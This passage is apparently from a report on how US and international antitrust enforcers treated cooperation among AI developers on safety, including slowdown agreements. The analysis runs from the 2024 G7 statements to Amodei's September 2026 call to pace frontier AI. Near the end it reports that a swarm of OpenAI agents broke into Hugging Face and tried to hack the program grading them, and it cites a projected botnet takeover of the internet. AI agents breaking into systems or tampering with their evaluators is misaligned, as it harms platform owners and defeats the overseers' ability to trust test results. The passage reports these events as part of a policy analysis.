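Ten weeks later the G7 competition authorities and policymakers met in Rome for a summit on generative AI. France had started these summits in 2019, during its G7 presidency, to discuss competition law in the digital economy, according to the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). In *G7 Competition Authorities against AI risks* (2024), the Italian competition authority AGCM, which hosted the summit, describes a closed meeting of 35 delegates on October 3 and 4. A working group had prepared a technical paper for the first day. On the second day the delegates discussed policy and regulation, and had a paper from the OECD. They then issued a "Digital Competition Communiqué".

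In October, the enforcers largely repeated their July concerns about competition. They worried about access to data, chips and skilled staff, about partnerships between AI companies and established technology firms, and about AI companies gaining enough power as buyers of creative work to dictate terms to its creators. They went a little further by suggesting that key building blocks of AI models, such as training data, might have to be openly available so that newcomers could compete. They also repeated the warning about security being used as an excuse to block interoperability.

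The October passage on collusion is clearer than its July counterpart because it describes algorithmic collusion. The authorities wrote that firms should not use "AI, machine learning, or algorithms to circumvent the competitive process", giving as examples the improper sharing of competitively sensitive information and "colluding via a pricing algorithm". The US Department of Justice read the passage the same way. *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Meet with G7 Enforcement Partners* (2024), its release on the summit, describes the danger as possible collusion or improper information sharing "using AI technologies".

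Law360's headline, *G7 Antitrust Chiefs Vow To Scope Collusion In AI Tech Sector* (2024), sounds like a warning to AI developers about their dealings with one another. The article quotes the sentence about pricing algorithms and reports that the authorities would scrutinize any anticompetitive practice in the market for AI technology. That is broad enough to include a slowdown agreement, but it doesn't refer to one specifically. The FTC declined to add anything to the group's public statements. A company lawyer who read the headline could have been more cautious about safety researchers' work with other companies than the communiqué justified.

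Unlike the July statement, the communiqué addresses safety. As quoted by AGCM, it says that AI-specific rules and "other regulatory and policy approaches" may help make AI systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy". It therefore leaves safety to governments, much as the US Supreme Court advised the engineers to take their case to Congress. That last quoted phrase about "approaches" is vague and, read generously, could cover a government-supervised safety forum. It doesn't cover a private agreement among rivals, which is neither regulation nor policy.

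### Two explanations for the silence

The July statement does not discuss cooperation between rivals for safety reasons. Accounts of the October communiqué from the Justice Department, Law360 and the Italian hosts do not mention a passage on it either. The officials may have seen no problem with such cooperation and so had nothing to warn about, or they may have known that companies wanted reassurance and declined to give it.

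A memo in which agency staff examined the Frontier Model Forum and found it harmless would be good evidence that the officials saw no problem. So would a favorable answer to a developer that had asked for advice on a joint project. The available evidence is weaker. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that called for "taking steps to stop unlawful collusion" in AI markets, as quoted by the Italian research institute IAI. Three months earlier the White House had announced the companies' promises to share safety information, and presumably it did not regard its own project as unlawful collusion. But this is evidence only of the White House's view, and only about information sharing. Vestager and Cardell did not work for Biden, and the FTC is supposed to form its own view of the law.

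No direct evidence has come to light that officials deliberately withheld reassurance, such as a developer's request that they turned down or an early draft with a friendly sentence about safety that was later cut. The delegates in Rome met behind closed doors. The July statement offers some indirect evidence. It says that some partnerships and investments "may not harm competition", and officials could easily have added a similar clause about safety testing. They also went out of their way to express suspicion of security claims. Both facts fit a decision to withhold reassurance, but they fit just as well with officials who were busy with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and never thought about safety testing.

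That duller explanation probably accounts for most of the silence, since the enforcers were writing about dominance and in Rome treated safety as work for regulators. But no single explanation covers all four kinds of cooperation. It is quite believable that the enforcers saw no problem with companies sharing information about dangers, but not that they saw none with a slowdown agreement, which plainly conflicts with what they wrote about choice and about the influence of a few companies. If any of them thought of such an agreement in 2024 and said nothing, approval is the least likely reason.

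The three explanations differ little in practice for a company deciding what to risk. Whichever is correct, the company has no text its lawyers can rely on and no new reason to stop doing what was already lawful.

### Who still stands behind the texts

Three of the four people who signed the July statement left office within about six months. Vestager's term ended at the end of November 2024, Kanter left in December and Khan in January 2025. Cardell was still the CMA's chief executive in July 2026, when she wrote to a parliamentary committee (*Response to the Chair from Sarah Cardell*, 2026), and in late November she posted an *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (2026) on the agency's blog.

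The Senate confirmed Gail Slater to Kanter's former post on March 12, 2025, according to her official profile, *Abigail Slater*. She left in February 2026 after the White House asked for her resignation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*. Omeed Assefi took over as acting head.

No successor appears to have publicly reaffirmed or disowned either statement. The Justice Department's press release on the July statement, *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission and U.K. Competition*, now carries a banner marking it as archived and possibly outdated. The banner is routine rather than a disavowal, since the Department has put the same one on the profile of Slater, President Trump's own appointee.

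The next G7 competition summit, in Ottawa on October 1 and 2, 2025, focused mainly on algorithmic pricing, which supports the view that this is what the authorities had meant by collusion. *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025), a release from Canada's Competition Bureau, lists delegates from the EU and every G7 country except the United States, although it still includes the Justice Department among the group's competition authorities. The American absence is consistent with less interest in joint texts, but the Bureau gives no reason for it. The delegates updated a compendium of each authority's approach to digital markets. The University of Toronto's list of G7 documents, *Ministerial and Other Meetings*, includes competition communiqués for 2023 and 2024 but none for 2025. France's Autorité de la concurrence still linked to the 2024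 communiqué with its copy of the Canadian release.

On December 4, 2026, the authorities met again, this time in Paris, for a summit on "key inputs" into AI, as the French hosts announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch reported that the G7's digital ministers had already welcomed work on that subject, which matches the first of the three risks from July 2024 almost word for word. AI companies had spent the autumn arguing about whether rivals could slow down together, but the summit's announced subject was still control of chips and data.

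## The 2025 change of US administration and the AI Action Plan

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who had sat on the FTC since 2024, replaced Khan as its chair on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Gail Slater took over the Antitrust Division in March. The Sherman Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it stayed the same, so a slowdown agreement between AI developers was as risky that spring as it had been a year earlier. But Khan and Kanter had worried mostly about large technology companies, while Ferguson and Slater also worried about regulators and the companies that ask for regulation.

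The FTC also moved closer to the White House. It is supposed to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Trump fired the two Democrats in March 2025, and after a Republican, Melissa Holyoak, left for another post, only Ferguson and Mark Meador remained. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of a Senate hearing that April, Ferguson denied that White House officials had asked him to take up or turn away cases, but said he had discussed policy with the president's advisers. White House statements on AI are therefore probably a better guide to the FTC's behavior than they were in 2023.

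### The statement on AI partnerships

Three days before Ferguson became chair, FTC staff published a report on the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ferguson and Holyoak voted to release it but objected to its fifth section, where staff listed possible harms, such as AI developers losing access to computing power and engineers. The study covered only three partnerships and took less than a year. The two commissioners advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", according to the law firm White & Case's *Eyes on AI*.

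In a joint statement, Ferguson and others warned that the FTC "must not charge headlong to regulate AI", but said it should be a "vigilant competition watchman" and stop the largest technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition. Ferguson repeated both points throughout 2025, but neither is about rivals cooperating on safety.

White & Case argues that the Trump administration's basic aims in AI enforcement remained close to Biden's. That seems right for dominance and partnerships. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for steps against unlawful collusion in AI markets, but collusion remained illegal. Like Biden's officials, the new officials at first said nothing about cooperation between AI companies on safety.

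### Suspicion of companies that ask for rules

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. He added that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Vance is not a competition enforcer, and he was discussing regulation rather than agreements between rivals.

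The enforcers soon expressed much the same suspicion. On April 28, in her first antitrust speech as head of the Division, Slater compared regulation in advance to a sledgehammer and antitrust enforcement after the fact to a scalpel. Nine days later Ferguson (2025), in *Competition in the 21st Century*, borrowed the comparison in a speech to competition officials in Edinburgh. He argued that an antitrust enforcer has to find specific conduct that hurts consumers or workers and then fit the remedy to it. A regulation, by contrast, burdens everyone and may keep small companies from ever growing large enough to compete. Worse, he said, powerful companies spend heavily to persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that raise their rivals' costs or shut them out, and they present these rules as "sensible, reasonable, or necessary". Ferguson said he had seen this himself as a senior lawyer in the Senate.

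He then applied the argument to AI, which he thought might be the first real challenge to the big technology companies in decades. He argued that early regulation could entrench those companies or drive AI developers abroad, so officials should not "assume the worst possible outcomes" and regulate on that basis. But he accepted that narrow rules for particular markets might sometimes be appropriate.

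People who want AI developers to slow down do start from the worst outcomes, because they think some of those would be irreversible. Antitrust enforcers wait for evidence of harm. That works for a price-fixing cartel, whose victims can claim damages afterwards, but much less well for irreversible harm, which Ferguson didn't address.

Ferguson said nothing that cast doubt on AI companies' immunity for joint lobbying. But he regarded requests for protective rules as a common trick of companies with market power, so developers could expect little help from him if they followed the Supreme Court's advice to the engineers and asked Congress for a mandatory pause.

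*Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), a speech he gave in Seoul on September 3, called for "regulatory optimism" about AI and warned antitrust enforcers, too, against stepping in too early. Ferguson said that new technology often brings competition to markets that seemed to lack it. His patience probably wouldn't extend to an agreement among AI companies to slow development, even one meant to improve safety. A new product can overtake a monopolist that enforcers have left alone, but not if the leading developers have agreed to hold that product back. In the same speech, Ferguson said that the last thing he wanted was a firm dominating some input to AI, such as chips, and using its position "to suppress or slow AI innovation". He was talking about a single dominant firm, but there is no obvious reason he would have been more tolerant of several firms doing the same by agreement.

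Slater's comments on AI in 2025 were mainly about variety. In a September speech at Fordham University, which White & Case quote, she said that open AI markets let "rivals with different approaches" compete, and that a choice of AI systems helps different viewpoints circulate. Two months earlier, in a lawsuit that online publishers had brought against the Washington Post and other news organizations, her Division told the court that the Sherman Act protects competition in the quality of information as well as in price. On that reasoning, AI developers also compete on safety, and they give up some of that competition when they all adopt one approach. Slater didn't draw this conclusion about AI safety, but the FTC later drew a similar one about advertising.

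### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. It lists actions the administration wanted federal agencies to take. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Companies could take encouragement from the plan, but it gave them no new rights.

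Under the plan, the FTC was to review every investigation begun under Biden to make sure that none relied on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It was also to review its final orders, consent decrees (binding settlements) and injunctions, and seek to change or cancel any that burdened AI in the same way. The White House didn't say which theories it meant. The review covered only cases, so it didn't affect Khan's speeches or the joint statement of July 2024.

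Another proposal was for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" among operators of critical infrastructure. Companies in many industries already use such centers to warn one another about hackers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security would create and run the AI-ISAC, which would be the first such center not tied to a single sector.

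Of the four kinds of safety cooperation, the plan most clearly supports sharing information about dangers, but that support is narrower than AI developers might want. The plan's information-sharing center is meant for cases such as a power company discovering that attackers can fool the AI system that balances its grid. If a developer discovers in its own laboratory that a new model deceives its testers, the warning may not count as a security threat, and the companies that most need to hear it are other developers, not power companies.

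The plan also supports testing. AGORA lists evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. But the plan calls for the government to examine advanced models together with the companies that make them, which is different from OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models. It also supports common standards through government bodies. It does not support a slowdown. In the plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS (2025) reproduced, the administration promised to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but the document's overall purpose was American dominance in what it called a race.

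The plan offers no antitrust protection for any of this cooperation. That mattered little for the AI-ISAC, because the 2015 cybersecurity law already exempted exchanges of cyber-threat information when the plan appeared, but it mattered more for joint testing and common standards. The White House could have asked Congress for an exemption or told the two agencies to explain what they would allow. The inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors came later and was separate from the plan.

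### The first order to go

*FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, reports that the FTC took its first action under the plan on December 22, 2025. The agency set aside its order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing service. Under Khan, the FTC had accused Rytr of helping customers write fake product reviews, and Rytr had settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented.

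In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador, with Rytr's consent, cancelled the settlement. They found that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the law. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of one, and the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation protected nobody, so any burden it placed on AI was undue.

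Although Rytr was a consumer protection case about one company's product and involved no agreement between rivals, it is a fair example of what the review could achieve. The FTC can cancel old orders that hold AI companies back, but it has no known order or case against AI developers for cooperating on safety. Uncertainty about the law held those developers back instead, and the review did not address it.

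### The truck makers' promise to California

While the White House was asking the FTC to be more lenient toward AI, the FTC was attacking joint commitments in other industries. One of those commitments resembles a slowdown agreement more closely than anything the agency had discussed in its statements about AI.

Four companies that make about 99 percent of America's heavy-duty trucks had signed an agreement, the Clean Truck Partnership, with California's air pollution regulator. They promised to follow the state's emissions rules and limit their output accordingly, even if a court ruled that California had no power to impose the rules. In August 2025 the FTC ended its investigation of the agreement after all four companies declared in writing that the agreement was unenforceable and that they would not try to enforce it against a competitor or sign a similar one with any state regulator.

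In a March 2026 speech, *America First Antitrust*, Meador (2026) called this regulation "laundered through a private agreement". He said some companies abuse economic power by evading competition through collusion or exclusion, while others "conscript government process as a competitive weapon against their rivals". He considered the truck makers' deal a textbook case of the second kind of abuse, and said companies had used environmental and diversity goals as cover for such behavior during the Biden years.

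Meador wasn't talking about AI, but the truck makers' case adds an option missing from Felstead's comparison of ways to pause AI development. A joint promise to a regulator falls between a pause required by law and a contract among developers. The leading AI developers would be in much the same position if they promised California to hold back their models even if a court later struck down the state's AI law. The state's signature would not necessarily protect them. How a court would have ruled is unknown because the truck makers gave in. Federal politics also played a part, since Trump had signed legislation revoking California's permission to set its own emissions standards.

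Meador's speech also discussed a company that tried to buy the only two firms with active clinical trials of a new heart valve treatment. The company argued that the purchases would help save lives, but Meador pointed to its internal documents, in which it called one of the firms a "competitive threat". He said that the FTC believes what executives write to one another before it believes theories about the benefits. AI developers who defended a joint delay as a safety measure could expect the agency to give their internal messages the same weight. A single email about how the delay would also keep a newcomer out might badly damage their defense.

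### The brand safety cases

The FTC gave its longest account of joint safety standards in a series of cases against advertising agencies, which buy advertising space for other companies. In the industry, "brand safety" means keeping a company's advertisements away from material that would embarrass it, such as pornography or terrorist propaganda.

The FTC first acted in June 2025, when it challenged the merger of Omnicom and IPG, two of the six largest advertising agencies. A September settlement order barred Omnicom from agreements that steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more of the six, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC announced a similar case against the last, Havas, in June.

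The FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) sets out the allegations most fully. The FTC alleges that in 2018 the six agencies formed a group inside their trade association and wrote a common "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content that no advertiser should support. They then worked through a second body, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), to spread the floor through the industry, and in June 2022 they added a category for "misinformation". According to the FTC, the head of GARM had suggested wording for that category with the conservative website Breitbart in mind. Together the six agencies handled about $81 billion of advertising in 2023, roughly half of the American total, so a website that fell below the floor could lose a lot of money.

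The FTC's complaint quoted an official of the agencies' trade association, who had said that on safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". It also quoted the head of GARM's reminder that the first rule of Fight Club is not to talk about Fight Club, and a document prepared for GARM's third anniversary that praised the agencies because they "collaborate not compete on safety".

Ferguson reasoned that the agencies had been competing on brand safety and had agreed to stop. When WPP published a brand-safety guide, for instance, Publicis set out to write a better one and keep it for its own clients. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said the agreement had deprived advertisers of "differentiated brand-safety standards" suited to their needs and had distorted "the marketplace of ideas". He cast the only vote for the April complaint because Meador, the one other commissioner, had recused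 himself.

All three companies settled on the day the FTC sued. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media-buying business, is typical. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. The order bars it from agreeing with other agencies to restrict business with any publisher because of the publisher's news or political commentary. WPP also may not direct its clients' advertising spending based on political viewpoint, outside standards of journalism or a publisher's commitment to diversity, though a client can still choose its own blacklist. WPP must pay for a monitor for five years, and the order lasts ten years.

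### How far the advertising cases apply to AI

The FTC acknowledged in its complaint that brand safety protections "are important to advertisers". It objected that rivals had set the standard together, and it cited *Professional Engineers* for the principle that a social goal does not excuse collusion. The FTC quoted the phrase "collaborate not compete on safety" as evidence of a conspiracy, though a phrase like that would sound like good citizenship at an AI company. This is the best evidence from this period that the agency under Ferguson would not treat cooperation between rivals more leniently just because they described it as safety work.

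Strict standards put an advertising agency at a disadvantage because they leave its clients with fewer places to advertise. The FTC argued that under the agreement, each agency "could rest assured" that its competitors were imposing the same limits on their own clients. This argument should particularly worry supporters of a slowdown, because they want the same reassurance.

Even so, the FTC treated the agencies' standard as something that might be defended. It defined a market and alleged that the agencies had power in it, which it would not need to prove under the per se rule. It also argued that the harm outweighed any benefits, and that the agencies could have achieved those benefits without an agreement. These are rule-of-reason arguments. AI developers with a common test for dangerous capabilities could at least try to answer them, for example by showing that no single developer could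 have created the test alone.

The advertising cases are a poor guide to AI in one important respect. Brand safety protects the advertisers who pay for it, and they want different things. An airline doesn't want its advertisement next to a report of a plane crash, while a clothing company may not care, so advertisers lose a useful choice when every agency applies one standard. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people who never bought it, and its customers may have little reason to pay for protecting them. Competition therefore does less to improve this kind of safety. *Professional Engineers* remains an obstacle for anyone who makes that argument in court, but Ferguson's point about advertisers losing a choice would be much weaker.

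Politics is the other big difference. The FTC's complaint opens with freedom of speech and the censorship of conservatives, then turns to competition. The law firm Proskauer calls the settlement terms "unusually prescriptive" and points to the prohibitions on political viewpoint and diversity. It is hard to know whether Ferguson would have pursued a joint standard that was equally restrictive but did not disadvantage any political side. How enforcers treat a shared standard among AI developers may therefore depend heavily on its subject. If developers agreed on how their chatbots should handle misinformation, that would closely resemble what the advertising agencies did, and Slater's remarks about viewpoints suggest that the Justice Department might have objected as well. An agreed test for whether a model can help to build a weapon would not obviously favor any political side.

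No court has decided whether the FTC was right about brand safety. The judge approved the orders because both sides had consented to them. In a separate lawsuit, Elon Musk's company X accused GARM's advertisers of an illegal boycott. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports that a court dismissed that lawsuit in March 2026, a month before the FTC sued. X and the advertisers' federation behind GARM settled their dispute in July, according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). GARM had shut down in August 2024, a month after a congressional committee accused it of probable antitrust violations and before the FTC brought any case.

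## The US guidelines on cooperation between competitors, 2024 to 2026

In April 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department published the Collaboration Guidelines, which explained how they would judge competitors' plans to work together. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 President Trump's officials asked the public what should replace them. The answer matters to AI developers because new guidelines could specify which kinds of safety cooperation the agencies would not challenge.

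### What the old guidelines offered

The agencies wrote the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) partly to reassure companies. The agencies thought companies might be giving up useful joint projects because they believed antitrust law was hostile to any agreement between rivals.

Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a kind of agreement that is normally illegal per se if it was reasonably necessary to a real joint effort. A real joint effort was one in which the companies combined money, technology or other assets to do something they could not do separately. Merely coordinating their decisions about output did not count.

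In the agencies' example, two of the three companies that make carburetors agree that one will design them only for even-numbered model years and the other only for odd-numbered ones. This saves some design and retooling costs but leaves car manufacturers with two suppliers each year instead of three, and the agencies would probably have called the agreement illegal per se. Two AI developers who took turns releasing models, so that each had longer to test, would be doing much the same thing. Safety would be a better reason than saving money, but the agencies also wrote, citing *Professional Engineers*, that a defense fails as a matter of law if it rests on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

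The agencies were much friendlier to joint research. They wrote that most joint research agreements are good for competition and that they typically judge such agreements under the rule of reason. They worried mainly that partners would do less research together than they would have done separately, for example by "slowing the pace" of it. They worried more when only a few companies had the specialized assets the research required, which fairly describes the most advanced AI. So the part of the guidelines most helpful to joint safety research also contained a plain objection to a slowdown agreement.

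Some of the practical advice would have suited AI developers who test one another's unreleased models. The agencies were more concerned about companies sharing current and future plans than old or aggregated data. They suggested keeping marketing staff out of a joint research project, or passing sensitive information through an independent third party.

The guidelines also had two "safety zones", which concerned protection from agency lawsuits, not product safety. The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if the partners together had no more than 20 percent of any market it affected. They also would not normally challenge joint research for its effect on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts had the means and incentive to do similar work. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

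The leading AI developers could have made little use of the 20 percent zone, because together they supply most of the market. The research zone was more promising, since it would have covered two developers looking for ways to detect deception by their models if three others could do comparable work on their own. But each developer that joined would have reduced the number outside, so a project that included all the leading companies would have lost the protection. Losing it would not in itself have made the project illegal, and the agencies stressed that many collaborations outside the zones were harmless or beneficial.

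Developers who wanted to set common safety standards got no help from the guidelines. A footnote said that the guidelines did not cover the possible harms of standard setting and warned that the agencies might still sue over them. Developers would also have struggled to cite the prevention of a disaster, because the agencies counted only benefits that they could verify and that might improve competition, and gave less weight to benefits that would arrive late.

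### The withdrawal

The FTC announced on December 11, 2024, that it had voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the guidelines, with Ferguson and Holyoak dissenting. The Justice Department withdrew them at the same time. In a joint statement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, the agencies wrote that courts had decided many important cases since 2000 and that the guidelines relied on policy documents no longer in force. They also objected that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes".

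The point about outdated documents is hard to dispute. The objection to safe harbors is weaker, since it would apply to almost any promise by an enforcer not to bring certain cases. The 2000 guidelines presented their safe harbors as a statement of enforcement policy, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

The agencies said they were withdrawing the guidelines partly because the text did not address how AI, algorithmic pricing and certain patterns of corporate acquisition affect competition. They didn't mention safety, and they offered no replacement guidance on AI. They advised companies considering a joint project to "review the relevant statutes and caselaw".

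In a footnote, the agencies kept in force a 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, an exception that is useful to AI developers. They stood by their view that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats "should not raise antitrust concerns", because such sharing is valuable and the information is very technical. Both reasons apply fairly well to a warning about a string of text that disables a model's safeguards, although the agencies did not say that the 2014 statement covered such warnings.

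Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to the timing of the withdrawal. The country would have a new president in 40 days, and Ferguson thought an outgoing commission should neither withdraw nor issue guidance. He agreed that the FTC should revisit its guidance from time to time. He did not defend anything in the guidelines, so his one-paragraph dissent does not show that he supported cooperation between rivals.

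Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, was more concerned about the companies. She wrote that withdrawing the guidelines without a replacement, or even a plan for one, "leaves businesses grasping in the dark". She answered the suggestion that companies could read the statutes and cases themselves by saying that not every business has antitrust lawyers readily available.

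Bedoya, a member of the majority, answered in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) that leaving flawed guidance in place was worse, because businesses might rely on it by mistake. He expected the new administration to issue its own guidance.

Holyoak's argument about lawyers applies more to a startup than to Google or Microsoft, and the largest AI developers were never likely to qualify for the 20 percent zone. But they lost a text in which the enforcers had written that most joint research is good for competition. A lawyer could have shown that sentence to an executive nervous about testing models with a rival.

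### The request of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry (docket ATR-2026-0001) asking for comments on new guidelines. Ferguson had chaired the FTC for 13 months by then, and the agencies had not restored the old guidelines. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, spoke for the Justice Department.

Assefi was more encouraging than Ferguson. He said that collaborations that promote competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged", and that replacing the guidelines was key to giving companies certainty. Ferguson said that enforcers owed businesses transparency and predictability, and that the times "may require" new guidelines. He criticized the withdrawal much more harshly than he had in his dissent, saying that the Biden administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses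 in the dark. Holyoak had used the same image in 2024.

In the Justice Department's announcement, the agencies asked which topics needed more guidance, and gave joint licensing and conditional dealing with competitors as possibilities. They also asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, with algorithmic pricing, information and data sharing, and collaborations over labor as examples. Finally, they asked which legal, economic or technological developments they should take into account.

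The announcement does not mention AI, safety or joint research. The agencies referred several times to innovation, which they said collaboration can support and anticompetitive conduct can stifle. They also said that new technologies had led to new kinds of alliances and to more requests for clarity. A developer could describe joint testing as an alliance of this kind, but the agencies did not. Of their examples, only information and data sharing overlaps with one of the four kinds of safety cooperation. Even there, the agencies may have been thinking mostly of prices, since they listed it right after algorithmic pricing.

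The questions were broad enough that commenters could raise AI safety. The agencies extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Safe harbors for AI, and their limits

Two free-market organizations filed detailed proposals on AI. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*, wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, though the views are his own. He was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021. He asked the agencies to state that they would not ordinarily challenge four types of collaboration on AI:

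- research, testing and other work that comes before a product goes on sale
- building shared infrastructure such as data centers and their power supply
- technical standards, including those for safety
- sharing information needed to benchmark privacy and security tools or to make data portable

Alden Abbott argues that companies won't start useful projects if they fear that enforcers will later mistake them for collusion, and that products or standards they might have made will be lost. He thinks this harm is unusually large in AI because the technology changes so fast that current market shares are a poor guide to future competition.

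On safety, he said developers should be able to agree on methods for testing models, ways to classify and report incidents, and measures to stop models from producing dangerous content. He argued that such cooperation can make companies bear harms they would otherwise impose on outsiders. He did not explain how the agencies could take this into account without departing from *Professional Engineers*.

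Abbott did say that safety must not become "a pretext for cartelization or exclusion", and the safe harbors would not cover agreements on output that aren't part of a joint project. That probably excludes a simple promise to delay new models, which would also cause the harm that worries Abbott most: products arriving late or never.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2026), a research and advocacy group, devoted its whole comment to AI safety and security. It wanted safe harbors for both, with Abbott's limits, and hoped voluntary cooperation would reduce the need for heavy regulation.

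CEI's best argument concerns a gap in the 2014 policy statement. The agencies wrote it with technical data in mind, such as IP addresses and the signatures of known attacks, but AI developers also want to tell one another about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed both among the flaws that developers should share information about. CEI asked the agencies to update the statement to cover this kind of information.

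CEI also gave a recent example of legal doubt, citing an article in which Madhavi Singh argued that the Project Glasswing coalition risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Under the project, Anthropic had given Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could use it for defense.

CEI was less persuasive when it extended the safe harbor to hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes make up. Customers notice these errors and prefer models that make fewer, so developers already have good reason to compete on accuracy.

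Other commenters wanted more room for innovation. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, proposed a revised safety zone for research and a new safe harbor for early-stage collaborations. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argued in an analysis of the inquiry that new guidelines were a chance for the agencies to address AI, but that overly detailed ones could discourage useful projects.

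As an example of an AI developer's own view, CEI cited Anthropic's June 2023 response to a request for comments from a different agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws". This was a much smaller request than asking for an exemption, because Anthropic was asking what existing law allowed.

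### Still waiting in December 2026

The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines, in draft or final form, by early December 2026. On July 1, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the agencies were still revising the old guidelines. It asked a panel of antitrust experts, including former senior enforcers, what a new version should cover. Several wanted the safety zones back. One of these experts had found bright lines "very helpful in counseling clients", even when disagreeing with where an agency had drawn them.

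In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) looked to Congress instead, discussing a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Some suggested that developers ask for a business review letter or an advisory opinion on a specific plan. One contributor preferred guidance to a statute because it is easier to amend or withdraw when it becomes outdated, though companies had seen in December 2024 how quickly guidance can be withdrawn. The same contributor warned the agencies not to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and the agencies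 would soon be weighing other social goals too.

### How much openness the inquiry shows

By opening the inquiry, the agencies showed that they think companies need written guidance on working with competitors, a change from the 2024 majority, which had referred companies to the statutes and cases. The inquiry is weaker evidence of a new attitude to AI safety, which the officials didn't mention when they launched it. In September 2026, months after the comment period closed, a senior US official said that enforcers still needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

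Developers have the most reason to be optimistic about sharing information on dangers. Officials of both parties have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. In an April 2026 memo quoted by CEI, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to help companies "better coordinate" against foreign firms that copy American models by training on their outputs. Kratsios doesn't enforce antitrust law, but his promise makes a lawsuit over such conversations less likely. Joint testing also has reasonable prospects if the agencies treat it as research and build on the 2000 guidelines, as they said they would.

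It is harder to predict how enforcers will treat common safety standards. The old guidelines don't help with this, and the FTC sued the advertising agencies over their brand safety standard while it was still collecting comments on the new guidelines. An AI developer would want the new guidelines to explain how its safety standard differs from the advertising agencies' standard.

Nothing in the inquiry suggests that the agencies would tolerate a slowdown agreement. The officials described the aim as helping companies to "collaborate and grow" without stifling innovation, and new guidelines based on those from 2000 would probably again list slower research among the harms. Supporters of a slowdown might even be worse off with new guidelines than with none, because the agencies could use them to reject in writing an idea they have so far addressed only in general terms.

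## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver and the US reply

On September 12, 2026, while the FTC and the Justice Department were still working on new guidelines, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for official help so that rival AI developers could slow down together. Ferguson's response three days later was the first public indication of how the Trump administration saw the idea.

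### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

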